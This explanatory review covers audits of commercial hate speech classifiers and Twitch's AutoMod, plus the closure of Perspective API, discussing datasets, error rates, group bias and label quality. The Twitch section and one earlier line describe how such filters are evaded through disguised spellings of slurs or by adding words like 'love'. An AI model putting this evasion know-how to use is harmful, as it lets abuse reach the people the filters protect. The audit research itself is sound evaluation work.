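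The third collection is *HateXplain*, for which Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gathered 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with many white supremacist users. They found the posts by searching for terms from hate speech lexicons. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. If most of them found the post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. Researchers can use the highlights to check whether a classifier relies on the same words as people. The three workers chose three different labels for 919 posts, which the team left out of its analysis.

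The fourth dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, comes from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019). It contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Workers judged whether each post could offend anyone and whether its author meant to offend. If a post referred to a group, they also wrote down the stereotype it implied. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

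Hartmann and colleagues treat ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus as tests of implicit hate speech. That description fits ToxiGen better, because about a quarter of the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus come from hate sites and many contain open insults.

### Error rates on each collection

Each service returns scores for several categories. The researchers picked the categories that best matched a collection's labels and used the highest of those scores. The table lists the false positive rate first and the false negative rate second.

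| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | – | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

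The table omits OpenAI's results on ToxiGen because the published figures contradict each other. The paper reports error rates of 5.6% and 33.2%, which imply an accuracy of about 81%, but it gives the accuracy as 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier account of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives error rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which do not fit that accuracy either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% would fit, so the discrepancy may come from a misplaced decimal point.

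Perspective and Google failed in opposite ways. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Google missed only 1.8% of toxic comments but flagged 58.4% of harmless ones.

Half of the Civil Comments sample was toxic, compared with 8% of the full collection. If the error rates stayed the same on a site where 80 of every 1,000 comments were toxic, Google would flag about 79 of the 80 toxic comments and about 537 of the 920 harmless ones. Perspective would flag about 63 toxic comments and 30 harmless ones. Nearly nine in ten of Google's flags would be mistakes, compared with about a third of Perspective's.

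Changing the threshold would help Perspective more than Google. Perspective usually scored hateful statements in ToxiGen above harmless ones (AUC 0.83), so it would have caught more hateful statements with a lower threshold. Google's AUC on Civil Comments was only 0.67, so no threshold would have separated toxic comments from harmless ones well.

Amazon and Perspective both had an AUC of about 0.97 on Civil Comments, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other collections. Jigsaw published Civil Comments and may have trained Perspective on it. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon probably trained its service on the same data. Good results on comments that were in a service's training data reveal little about how it will perform on a new site. The overall results for Civil Comments and ToxiGen cover only texts on which all raters agreed, so error rates on borderline texts are probably higher.

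On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts, possibly in part because the collection's creators searched for words common in hate speech, so even the posts labelled normal contain many such words. The paper describes all its samples as evenly split, but the HateXplain figures fit a sample in which about 59% of posts count as hateful, which is the combined share of hateful and offensive posts in the original collection. The audit therefore probably counted an error when a service correctly classified a post as offensive but not hateful.

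### Differences between groups

For each group, the researchers calculated pinned AUC, Jigsaw's early measure of bias. This measure can change with the share of toxic texts in a group, but they reduced the problem by balancing each group's texts so that half were toxic. The table gives the results for Civil Comments.

| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
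| Asian people | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Black people | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Disabled people | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Jewish people | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Latino people | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Muslim people | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

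Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+ people and second worst on those about Black people. Microsoft did worst on comments about Black people. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's text that the services handled content about Black people better than content about any other group except women.

Google's result on ToxiGen was the most extreme. The sample contained 400 statements about Jewish people, half hateful and half harmless. Google flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

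The services also missed abuse against some groups more often than others. Most of them often missed hate speech against disabled people, and Microsoft's service was especially likely to miss hate speech against Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the developers' training data contained too few examples of abuse against these groups.

Some samples are small, with 130 Civil Comments about Latino people and 202 ToxiGen statements about women. The texts about each group also differ. If the comments about one group include more sarcasm or quoted insults, a service will make more errors on them even when it treats the groups equally. The second experiment avoids this by using the same sentences for both groups in each comparison.

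### Swapping one identity term for another

Garg and colleagues introduced the method, counterfactual token fairness, in their work on toxicity classifiers. A tester takes a text x, replaces its identity term with others, and checks how much the score changes. If f(x) is the score of the original text and x′ is a version with a different term, then:

Gap for x = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all versions x′

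The gap for a whole test set is the average of the gaps for its texts. Garg and colleagues' original model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a gap of 0.96 for that pair.

A model can have a gap of zero and still be wrong. The researchers built another version that replaced many identity terms with one neutral marker. It scored both sentences at 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both.

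Hartmann and colleagues compared each marginalised group with a dominant one, such as Muslims with Christians or Black people with white people. They kept the sign of the difference:

Score for a pair = f(text with the dominant group) − f(text with the marginalised group)

Suppose a service scores "My new neighbour is Christian" at 0.30 and "My new neighbour is Muslim" at 0.42. The score for the pair is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. A negative score means the service rates the sentence about the marginalised group as more hateful. Garg and colleagues' gap would be 0.12, which gives the size of the difference but not its direction. However, signed scores can cancel out when averaged, so a pair at −0.12 and another at +0.12 average to zero.

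The test assumes that swapping the term does not change how harmful the text is. This is reasonable for "My new neighbour is Muslim", but not for every text. One HateXplain post in the audit accuses Jews of running the government and wanting to control the masses. The researchers' altered version makes the same claim about Christians. The original repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a classifier should score it as more harmful. Other swaps change more than one thing. For example, the audit replaces "trans", which describes gender identity, with "straight", which describes sexual orientation.

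Garg and colleagues measured how much abuse a model misses when it learns to ignore such differences. They retrained their model with a penalty for scoring the two versions of a comment differently. At the strongest setting, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. But among toxic comments containing identity terms, the retrained model missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, swapping the term would have changed how insulting the comment was.

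The audit used 25,738 pairs made from Jigsaw's template sentences and 9,190 made from HateXplain posts. The researchers reported harmless and hateful texts separately because the assumption is more likely to hold for harmless ones.

Scores for LGBTQIA+ people were the most negative overall, and were negative for every service on both sets of texts. Terms for gay people averaged −0.24, so a harmless sentence scoring 0.30 with "straight" might score 0.54 with "gay". The differences for women and Black people were small, and Asian people faced little bias. Most services gave sentences about Latino people slightly lower scores than the same sentences about white people, which could mean less protection if the services also score abuse of Latino people too low. The sample had too few sentences about disabled people to support any conclusion about them.

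OpenAI's service appeared the least biased. Amazon's had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, but only on harmless texts. Differences were generally larger on harmless texts than on hateful ones. A sentence that already contains a slur or a threat may score 0.95 whichever group it names, which leaves the identity term little room to raise the score.

### Which words caused the errors

The researchers used Shapley values to find out which words led to the mistakes. In game theory, these values divide a joint reward among players according to how much each one adds on average. Here the players are words and the reward is the hate speech score. The software hides some of the words, records the score, and repeats this with different words hidden.

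| Words the service can see | Invented score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "gay" | 0.60 |
| "wedding" | 0.05 |
| "gay wedding" | 0.50 |

Revealing "gay" first raises the score from 0.05 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.55. Revealing it after "wedding" raises the score from 0.05 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.45. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. Revealing "wedding" first changes nothing, and revealing it second lowers the score by 0.10, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between the score for the whole phrase and the score with every word hidden.

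For a text of n words, the value of word i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is a set of words other than word i, |S| is the number of words in it, and f(S) is the score when only those words are visible. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

A 20-word text has more than a million such combinations, so the software estimates the values from a smaller number of them. Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain but still needed more than a million queries. Perspective and Microsoft's service limited the rate of queries, and the work on those two ran continuously for two weeks.

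Identity terms were among the main causes of false positives. On ToxiGen, "gay", "Muslim", "Chinese" and "Christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives, and "queer" and "black" were among Perspective's. The words that contributed most to missed hate speech on ToxiGen were often pleasant ones, such as "lucky", "health" and "brave". Gröndahl and colleagues had exploited this weakness in 2018 by adding "love" to hateful texts.

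The analysis covered only mistakes, so it does not show whether "gay" contributed as much to correct decisions. Some of the top results were fragments such as "uts" and "ist", which are hard to interpret.

Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the mistakes (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives) and classified each by its likely cause. The table gives the main categories for false positives.

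| Share of each service's false positives | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful subject without endorsing it | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur in a non-hateful or exaggerated context | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
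| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Hateful after all, according to the coder | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Neutral mentions made up a smaller share of Perspective's errors than of any other service's, which may reflect Jigsaw's years of work on that fault. However, these shares are not error rates. Neutral mentions made up a slightly smaller share of Google's errors than of Amazon's, but Google made far more mistakes on harmless text.

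Implicit hate speech made up between 19% and 28% of each service's false negatives. In another 8% to 15%, the text referred to a group by an unusual name that the service apparently did not recognise. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3%. The low share of altered spelling doesn't prove that the services could handle disguised insults, because most people whose text is in these collections were not trying to get past a filter.

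The coders looked at the Shapley values while classifying the mistakes, so their categories are not independent evidence that identity terms caused the mistakes. When both coders classified the same texts separately, their agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### A possible reason for Google's results

Hartmann and colleagues call Google's high false positive rate alarming and find some of its results hard to explain. The service did very badly on texts about Muslims in the first experiment, but replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" made little difference in the second.

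Google's service scores text for subjects such as health, religion and belief, finance, and firearms, as well as for insults and toxicity, which may explain both results. A high score for religion may mean only that the text is about religion. If the researchers included such categories when they took the highest score, they would have counted harmless sentences about Judaism or Islam as flagged. They would have counted sentences about Christianity too, so swapping the religions would have changed little.

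The results by group fit this explanation. On both Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Google's three lowest pinned AUCs were for disabled, Jewish and Muslim people, the groups most closely connected with health and religion. The words that led to its false positives included "Mormon", "Hindu", "weapon" and "tax".

The paper does not list the categories that went into each result. It reports that Google's false positive rate stayed high under several combinations of categories, so the service may flag too much whichever ones a site uses. But a site that used only the toxicity and insult scores might get much better results than the audit found.

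### How reliable the labels are

An audit counts a decision as wrong when it differs from the label, but Hartmann and colleagues' own coders often doubted the labels. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of false negatives to be harmless, and they were unsure about roughly another 10% to 18%.

HateXplain's labels look particularly uncertain. Agreement between Mathew and colleagues' workers was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which a new model disagreed with the label, out of 1,922 in the test set. They found problems with 335 of them, including posts labelled "normal" that contained degrading language about a group. They reviewed only disagreements, so the check could make their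 model look better but not worse. Still, if many "normal" posts are abusive, the services' measured false positive rates of 41% or more on HateXplain are overestimates.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus has a similar weakness. About 82% of the workers who labeled its posts were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that the labels may be biased against dialects. Since fewer than 10% of the posts show signs of African American English, the corpus is also a poor test of whether a service treats that dialect fairly.

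Doubtful labels affect the second experiment least. If a service scores "My new neighbour is Muslim" well above the same sentence about a Christian, it has a problem regardless of how raters judged the sentences. The finding that the services were biased against gay people is therefore better supported than any single error rate in the audit.

### Thresholds chosen by customers

Each customer decides what to do with the scores. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) explains that a site can use them to warn commenters, to sort comments for moderators, and to publish low-scoring comments without human review.

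Hartmann and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in the third experiment, well below the default of 0.8 in the Coral Project's plugin for Perspective. Taking the highest of several scores also makes a flag more likely than using one score. The audit's error rates therefore apply to the researchers' settings, and a customer with other settings could get quite different rates.

Of the five companies, only Jigsaw gave customers detailed advice on choosing thresholds. OpenAI said that customers should choose them carefully but did not explain how. Google told customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". A small newspaper would have to label hundreds of its own comments to find a suitable threshold, and far more to compare error rates between groups.

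### Changes to the services since 2024

Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it in March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, rates the severity of hate speech and other harms at several levels and supports more languages, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The audit therefore tested a Microsoft product that new customers had little reason to choose. Jigsaw is also closing Perspective, the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

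The companies can also change a service without telling anyone. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which version of their model the researchers tested, so if a later audit produced different results, researchers might not be able to tell what had changed.

Later research supports the broader finding that the choice of service matters. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and large language models such as GPT-4o, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, especially for certain groups. A site that switches supplier may therefore change which groups it protects without changing its rules, though the comparison does not establish which system was right.

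### Recommendations and human review

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the companies work with the most affected groups to recalibrate their models. Recalibration would help where scores for a group are consistently too high, but not where a service cannot distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones. They also recommend that companies publish their models' weaknesses, identify each model version, and give customers thresholds for particular uses, which would take little effort. For instance, if a company warned that its model misses most implicit hate speech, a site using it would know where it still needs human moderators.

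The researchers also want better access for outside auditors. They note that the EU's rules on researchers' access to platform data do not cover suppliers such as Jigsaw. Auditors may also have to pay for every query. At the prices in the paper, testing a million 100-character texts would cost about $500 with Google and $100 with Amazon. In *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), a Weizenbaum Institute interview about the audit, Hartmann said he was working on methods that need fewer queries, so that journalists and campaign groups could afford them.

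The Conversation AI research project, which Jigsaw started with another Google team, advised against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggested using it to help human moderators choose what to review. Some customers used it for more than that. According to a Jigsaw press release, the gaming platform FACEIT used toxicity scores to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator.

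An appeal can correct a mistaken ban only after the ban is imposed, and only if the player files one. Having a moderator review the case before a decision is safer, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may trust a high score too readily. If Google's service flags nearly every statement about Jewish people, a moderator has to reject about half of those flags on a sample like ToxiGen's, and more on an ordinary site, where most such statements are harmless.

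## The 2025 audit of Twitch's chat filter

A commercial moderation service returns scores, so Hartmann and colleagues had to choose the categories and the threshold themselves. On a working platform, a tester can post a message under settings that real users have and see whether other users can read it, so the threshold is a real one. But the tester sees no scores, and so cannot calculate an AUC or tell how close a wrong decision was to the threshold. Other filters may also stop the message before it reaches the one being tested, and the platform may treat the tester as an attacker.

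In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on AutoMod, the filter for viewers' chat messages on Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. Twitch launched AutoMod in December 2016. It holds back suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can set its strictness for each category of content, from 0 (no filtering) to 4. More than 80% of channels use it, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*.

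### Private streams and separate accounts

Sending thousands of hateful messages to a public chat would harm the people who read them, so Shukla and colleagues needed a platform where nobody else would see the test. They also wanted a filter that used machine learning, because testing a keyword list would only show how complete the list was. They surveyed 43 large platforms and also considered Discord, a chat service. Discord relied on keywords to moderate text, and Reddit needed plug-ins for machine learning. They chose Twitch, which had its own machine-learning filter, allowed private streams and gave a reason for each message it held.

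The researchers took most of their texts from existing collections, and every member of the team agreed in advance to work with such material. The messages broke Twitch's terms of service, but the team relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case in which a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not a crime. Twitch banned the team's accounts, apparently as suspected fraud, so the researchers had to create about 30 of them.

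Each run used three accounts. One sent the messages, another read the chat as a viewer would and recorded what appeared, and the third received Twitch's notices about held messages. Each notice listed the category and the words that caused the hold.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, drawn mainly from a set of more than 107,000 comments. At their rate of 0.43 messages per second, one set of accounts would take about eight days to send them all without stopping. Twitch also lets developers check a message against AutoMod without posting it, but developers in the forum thread *Upcoming changes to the “Check AutoMod Status” API endpoint* discuss limits of five checks a minute or 50 an hour. At the hourly limit, 300,000 checks would take 250 days.

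The comments came from ToxiGen, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, DynaHate and the Implicit Hate Corpus. People wrote the DynaHate comments to fool a classifier, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from hate communities and their followers. The researchers counted a post in the Social Bias Inference Corpus as hateful only if every rater had found it offensive. They kept only the ToxiGen statements on which a separate classifier strongly agreed with the label, which matters because ToxiGen's labels are often wrong.

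### Messages that vanished

Some messages reached neither the chat nor the list of held messages. The researchers found them by comparing what they had sent with what the other two accounts received. Most of the missing messages contained particular slurs, so the team suspects that another, undocumented filter blocks such messages across Twitch before AutoMod checks them.

The audit counts these messages as caught. Its results therefore describe Twitch's automatic filtering as a whole, and they overstate AutoMod's performance wherever the earlier filter removed the messages. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, the earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the caught hate against Black people, compared with 6.1% for Jews and 8.6% for Muslims. The n-word was the most common term in the vanished messages. A site-wide filter that covers the best-known slur against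 one group but few slurs against others will protect the groups unequally.

### Results at the strictest setting

For the main test, the researchers switched on all four filters for discrimination and slurs at level 4.

| | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
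| All four | 22% | 16% |

Twitch's filter caught 6.8% of the hateful messages in the two collections of implicit hate, ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus. It also rarely held the harmless messages in those collections.

On DynaHate, Twitch's filter caught hateful and harmless texts at the same rate, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. Many DynaHate texts are copies of other texts with small edits that reverse the correct label, so the same offensive word can appear in both the hateful and the harmless version. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless texts that Twitch caught contained profanity.

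The overall figure of 22% depends heavily on the mix of collections. The collections' sizes imply that about three-quarters of the caught hateful messages came from DynaHate, and a simple average of the four rates would be 18%. Neither number estimates how much of the hate posted on Twitch gets past the filter, because none of the texts came from Twitch chat.

Making the filter stricter barely helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3% of hateful messages at level 1 and 6.4% at level 4.

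### Differences between kinds of hate

The researchers also sent hateful messages of each kind with only the matching filter switched on.

| Hateful messages caught | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
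| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

Shukla and colleagues describe hate about race, ethnicity and religion as the least flagged, at 12.3%, although their figure for disability is lower. These overall rates are a poor guide to either category, because the ranking reflects the choice of texts as much as the filters. More than three-quarters of the disability messages came from ToxiGen, where Twitch missed nearly everything, but on DynaHate it caught a larger share of hate about disability than of any other kind. Hate about race, ethnicity and religion was flagged least often on two collections and most often on ToxiGen.

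The vanished messages complicate the comparison further. The paper reports that they made up 54.8% of the "examples" about sex, sexuality and gender, which probably means 54.8% of the messages that Twitch caught rather than of all messages sent. The equivalent figure for ToxiGen is 44.3%, and an undocumented slur filter could hardly have removed that share of all messages from a collection that contains almost no slurs. If so, AutoMod itself caught only about 8% of hate about sex, sexuality and gender, the lowest share of the four.

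### Adding slurs, removing hostility and changing the spelling

To find out what triggered the filter, the researchers took 110 offensive posts that Twitch had missed and checked that none contained a slur. One was a joke implying that Black people are criminals. They then replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur for the same group and sent the posts again. Twitch caught all 110. The posts had been just as hostile before, so the slurs made the difference. The earlier filter may have caught some of them, since it also blocks slurs.

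Next, the team tested harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden terms "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear. The team picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational, supportive or neutral sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4. One of the sentences was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way".

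The researchers chose phrases that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't represent false positives in ordinary chat. In the main test, Twitch caught only 16% of harmless messages. A moderator can also release a held message, though by then the conversation may have moved on. Still, the result shows that when a message contains one of these phrases, a friendly sentence around the phrase makes almost no difference to whether Twitch catches it.

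Finally, the team used GPT-4o to disguise 50 sensitive words and phrases in six ways. Twitch's filter had caught all 50 in their normal spelling. It caught 42% with the least effective disguise and none with the most effective, averaging 17% across all six. For a few very common slurs, including the n-word, it recognised every disguise but one.

A robustness test needs to check that human readers can still understand the disguised words, and the paper reports no such check. GPT-4o also wrote a new sentence for each version, so more than the spelling changed. But a drop from 100% to 17% is too large for either problem to explain all of it, especially since the rest of the sentence seems to have little effect on the filter's decisions.

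### How reliance on particular words explains the results

All three results make sense if AutoMod decides mostly by whether a message contains certain words. Adding a slur to a hostile joke adds a word the filter can detect. A supportive sentence that contains such a word gets blocked because its meaning counts for little, and a new spelling hides the word from the filter. Raising the strictness level can't fix this, because the filter has nothing to detect in a hostile message with no suspicious words.

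AutoMod apparently reacts to a limited set of words and phrases, some of which are harmless. The researchers call this "reliance on slurs", which is slightly too narrow because the phrases in the test of harmless sentences were not slurs. AutoMod differs from the early version of Perspective, which penalised ordinary identity terms. It let through 98% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which are about minority groups.

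The audit can't show how AutoMod works internally. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning, and a trained classifier that gives a few words very high weights would behave much like a keyword list.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the slur test. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the hateful messages that Twitch had missed, and 89.8% had none. But most texts in ToxiGen contain no profanity, so most of the missed messages would have contained none even if AutoMod ignored swearing. The researchers also treat these messages as implicit hate, although hate can be explicit without swearing, as in "I hate immigrants".

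The team also tested whether AutoMod uses the rest of the conversation. Of 100 hateful posts sent on their own, Twitch blocked 35. When the team mixed in 100 harmless posts, it blocked the same 35. This result would be expected from a filter that judges each message separately, but a filter that understood conversations might do the same, because the added posts were unrelated and didn't change the meaning of the hateful ones. A better test would use replies that are harmless after one message and abusive after another. USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023) reports that researchers improved moderation performance by 35% when they gave their models the most useful context from live chats.

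### Whether the labels match Twitch's rules

Twitch might have let some messages through because they didn't break its rules. The Social Bias Inference Corpus records whether a post is offensive, a broader category than hate speech. Some offensive posts might have triggered AutoMod's filters for sexual content, hostility or profanity, but the main test did not cover those filters.

This is unlikely to explain most of the misses. Twitch's rules forbid comments that perpetuate negative stereotypes, so they cover much of the implicit hate in the test. Correcting for wrong labels wouldn't raise the detection rate much either. If only about two-thirds of ToxiGen's toxic labels were right, as human raters found in the earlier check, and Twitch had caught only real hate, its detection rate on that dataset would rise from 7% to about 10%.

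The researchers also gave Twitch's written rules to seven language models and asked them to judge 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. AutoMod caught a much smaller share of the hate than these models did. The models often agreed with the messages' labels, which suggests that the labels fit Twitch's rules reasonably well. However, the message collections are public, so the models may have seen some of the texts and labels in training.

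### Moderators and the speed of live chat

AutoMod is only one of Twitch's defences. Streamers can block their own lists of words, and channel moderators can delete messages or ban users. Twitch (2022) reported that in the first half of 2022, AutoMod and these lists withheld 75.7 million messages, and moderators removed another 21.3 million by hand. The figures cover every kind of unwanted message, so they don't show how much of the hate missed by AutoMod is later removed by moderators.

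Moderators usually act after a message has appeared, so viewers sometimes read abuse before anyone can remove it. Twitch gave this as a reason for building AutoMod in *Moderators are the sword. Now AutoMod is the shield* (2016). A miss by AutoMod therefore does some harm even in a well-run channel, and more where no moderator is watching.

Twitch may use a simple filter because live chat moves quickly. A newspaper can hold a comment for an hour, but a chat message that arrives a minute late may be useless. Twitch handled millions of messages a day in 2016. Shukla and colleagues compared the accuracy of AutoMod and the language models, but not their speed or cost at that volume, so the comparison doesn't prove that Twitch could replace AutoMod with a language model.

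Twitch could still use a slower model for part of the work. Messages held by AutoMod are already waiting for a moderator, so a language model could release the clearly harmless ones without delaying other messages. It could also check messages after they appear and remove hateful ones within seconds. Some viewers would still see them, but this would probably be faster than waiting for a moderator to notice.

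### Changes at Twitch since the audit

Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. Twitch does not appear to have replied in public, and it did not present any of its later changes as a response.

In 2025 Twitch began testing a tool that shows streamers whether their current settings would allow, hold or block a phrase, according to *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* in the streamer newsletter Gaming Careers. A streamer who runs a channel about LGBTQ issues could use it to find that AutoMod blocks ordinary sentences, but the tool doesn't make the filter better at distinguishing them from hateful ones. The streamer could allow a blocked phrase, but the researchers point out that this would also let through hateful messages that contain it.

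Twitch also introduced prompts that ask people to reconsider a potentially harmful message before they send it. The prompts began as an experiment in August 2024, before the audit, according to Dataconomy's *Sending sass Twitch's AI might have the last laugh* (2024). Twitch completed the rollout in 2025. A prompt may stop someone who is momentarily angry, but a determined harasser can ignore it.

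AutoMod remains in use. In 2026 Twitch named it among the AI features that individuals can't opt out of, according to DeFelice's *Twitch Adds AI Training Opt-Out Setting for Streamers*.

Twitch's report to the European Commission for 2025 lists 470,558 notices about hate speech and 45,368 enforcement actions under its own rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026). These counts of complaints and decisions don't measure how often AutoMod is wrong. The Commission's programme also includes a test in which independent organisations report suspected hate speech and time the platform's reaction. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) shows that only five platforms, not including Twitch, received relevant reports in the round held in late 2025.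 The EU has not designated Twitch as a very large online platform, so researchers can't use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to request its internal data.

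## The end of Perspective and the move to language models

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool like Perspective has fallen, and Jigsaw's mission is turning to other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and isn't offering customers direct help with migration.

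Perspective was free and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Both publishers and researchers relied on it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 are critiques and 83 tested Perspective as a classifier. The other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to grade language models' output. Any fault in Perspective could affect the findings of these 140 papers.

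### Scores that matched no real-world rate

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. But Jigsaw told its raters to label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the model learned a broader category than the one described to users.

Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a balance that no ordinary site has. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that collection were toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds would be 4 × 0.08 / 0.92, or about 0.35 to 1, so only about 26% of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. A researcher who read the score as a probability would greatly overestimate the amount of abuse.

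The scores were not comparable between languages either. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point could not raise the score. Jigsaw's documentation omitted this limit.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's models without letting users choose a fixed version. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them there. Retraining made sense because slurs and code words change, but a researcher who measured less toxicity in a later year could not tell whether people had become more polite or the model had changed.

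RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models continue them with toxic text. Its toxicity labels came from Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks.

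After the closure, nobody can repeat such a check. Published results for Perspective describe the version running on the day of the test, but researchers often didn't record the date or the threshold.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from a language model's training data and then to grade the finished model. Because Perspective over-flagged African American English and posts by LGBTQ people, the filter would have removed too much of both. A model trained on the remaining text may understand those groups less well. Grading with Perspective cannot detect this, because a model scores well if it avoids the words Perspective penalises.

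Researchers also trained new toxicity classifiers on Perspective's labels and tested them by how well they matched Perspective. If a classifier repeated Perspective's mistakes, they were marked correct, just as a classifier's answers can be marked correct when they repeat raters' misreadings of a dialect.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper and does not measure how much these loops distorted results. It also points out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. The amount of criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

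### What an archive can replace

To preserve a baseline, *Bye Bye Perspective API* released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

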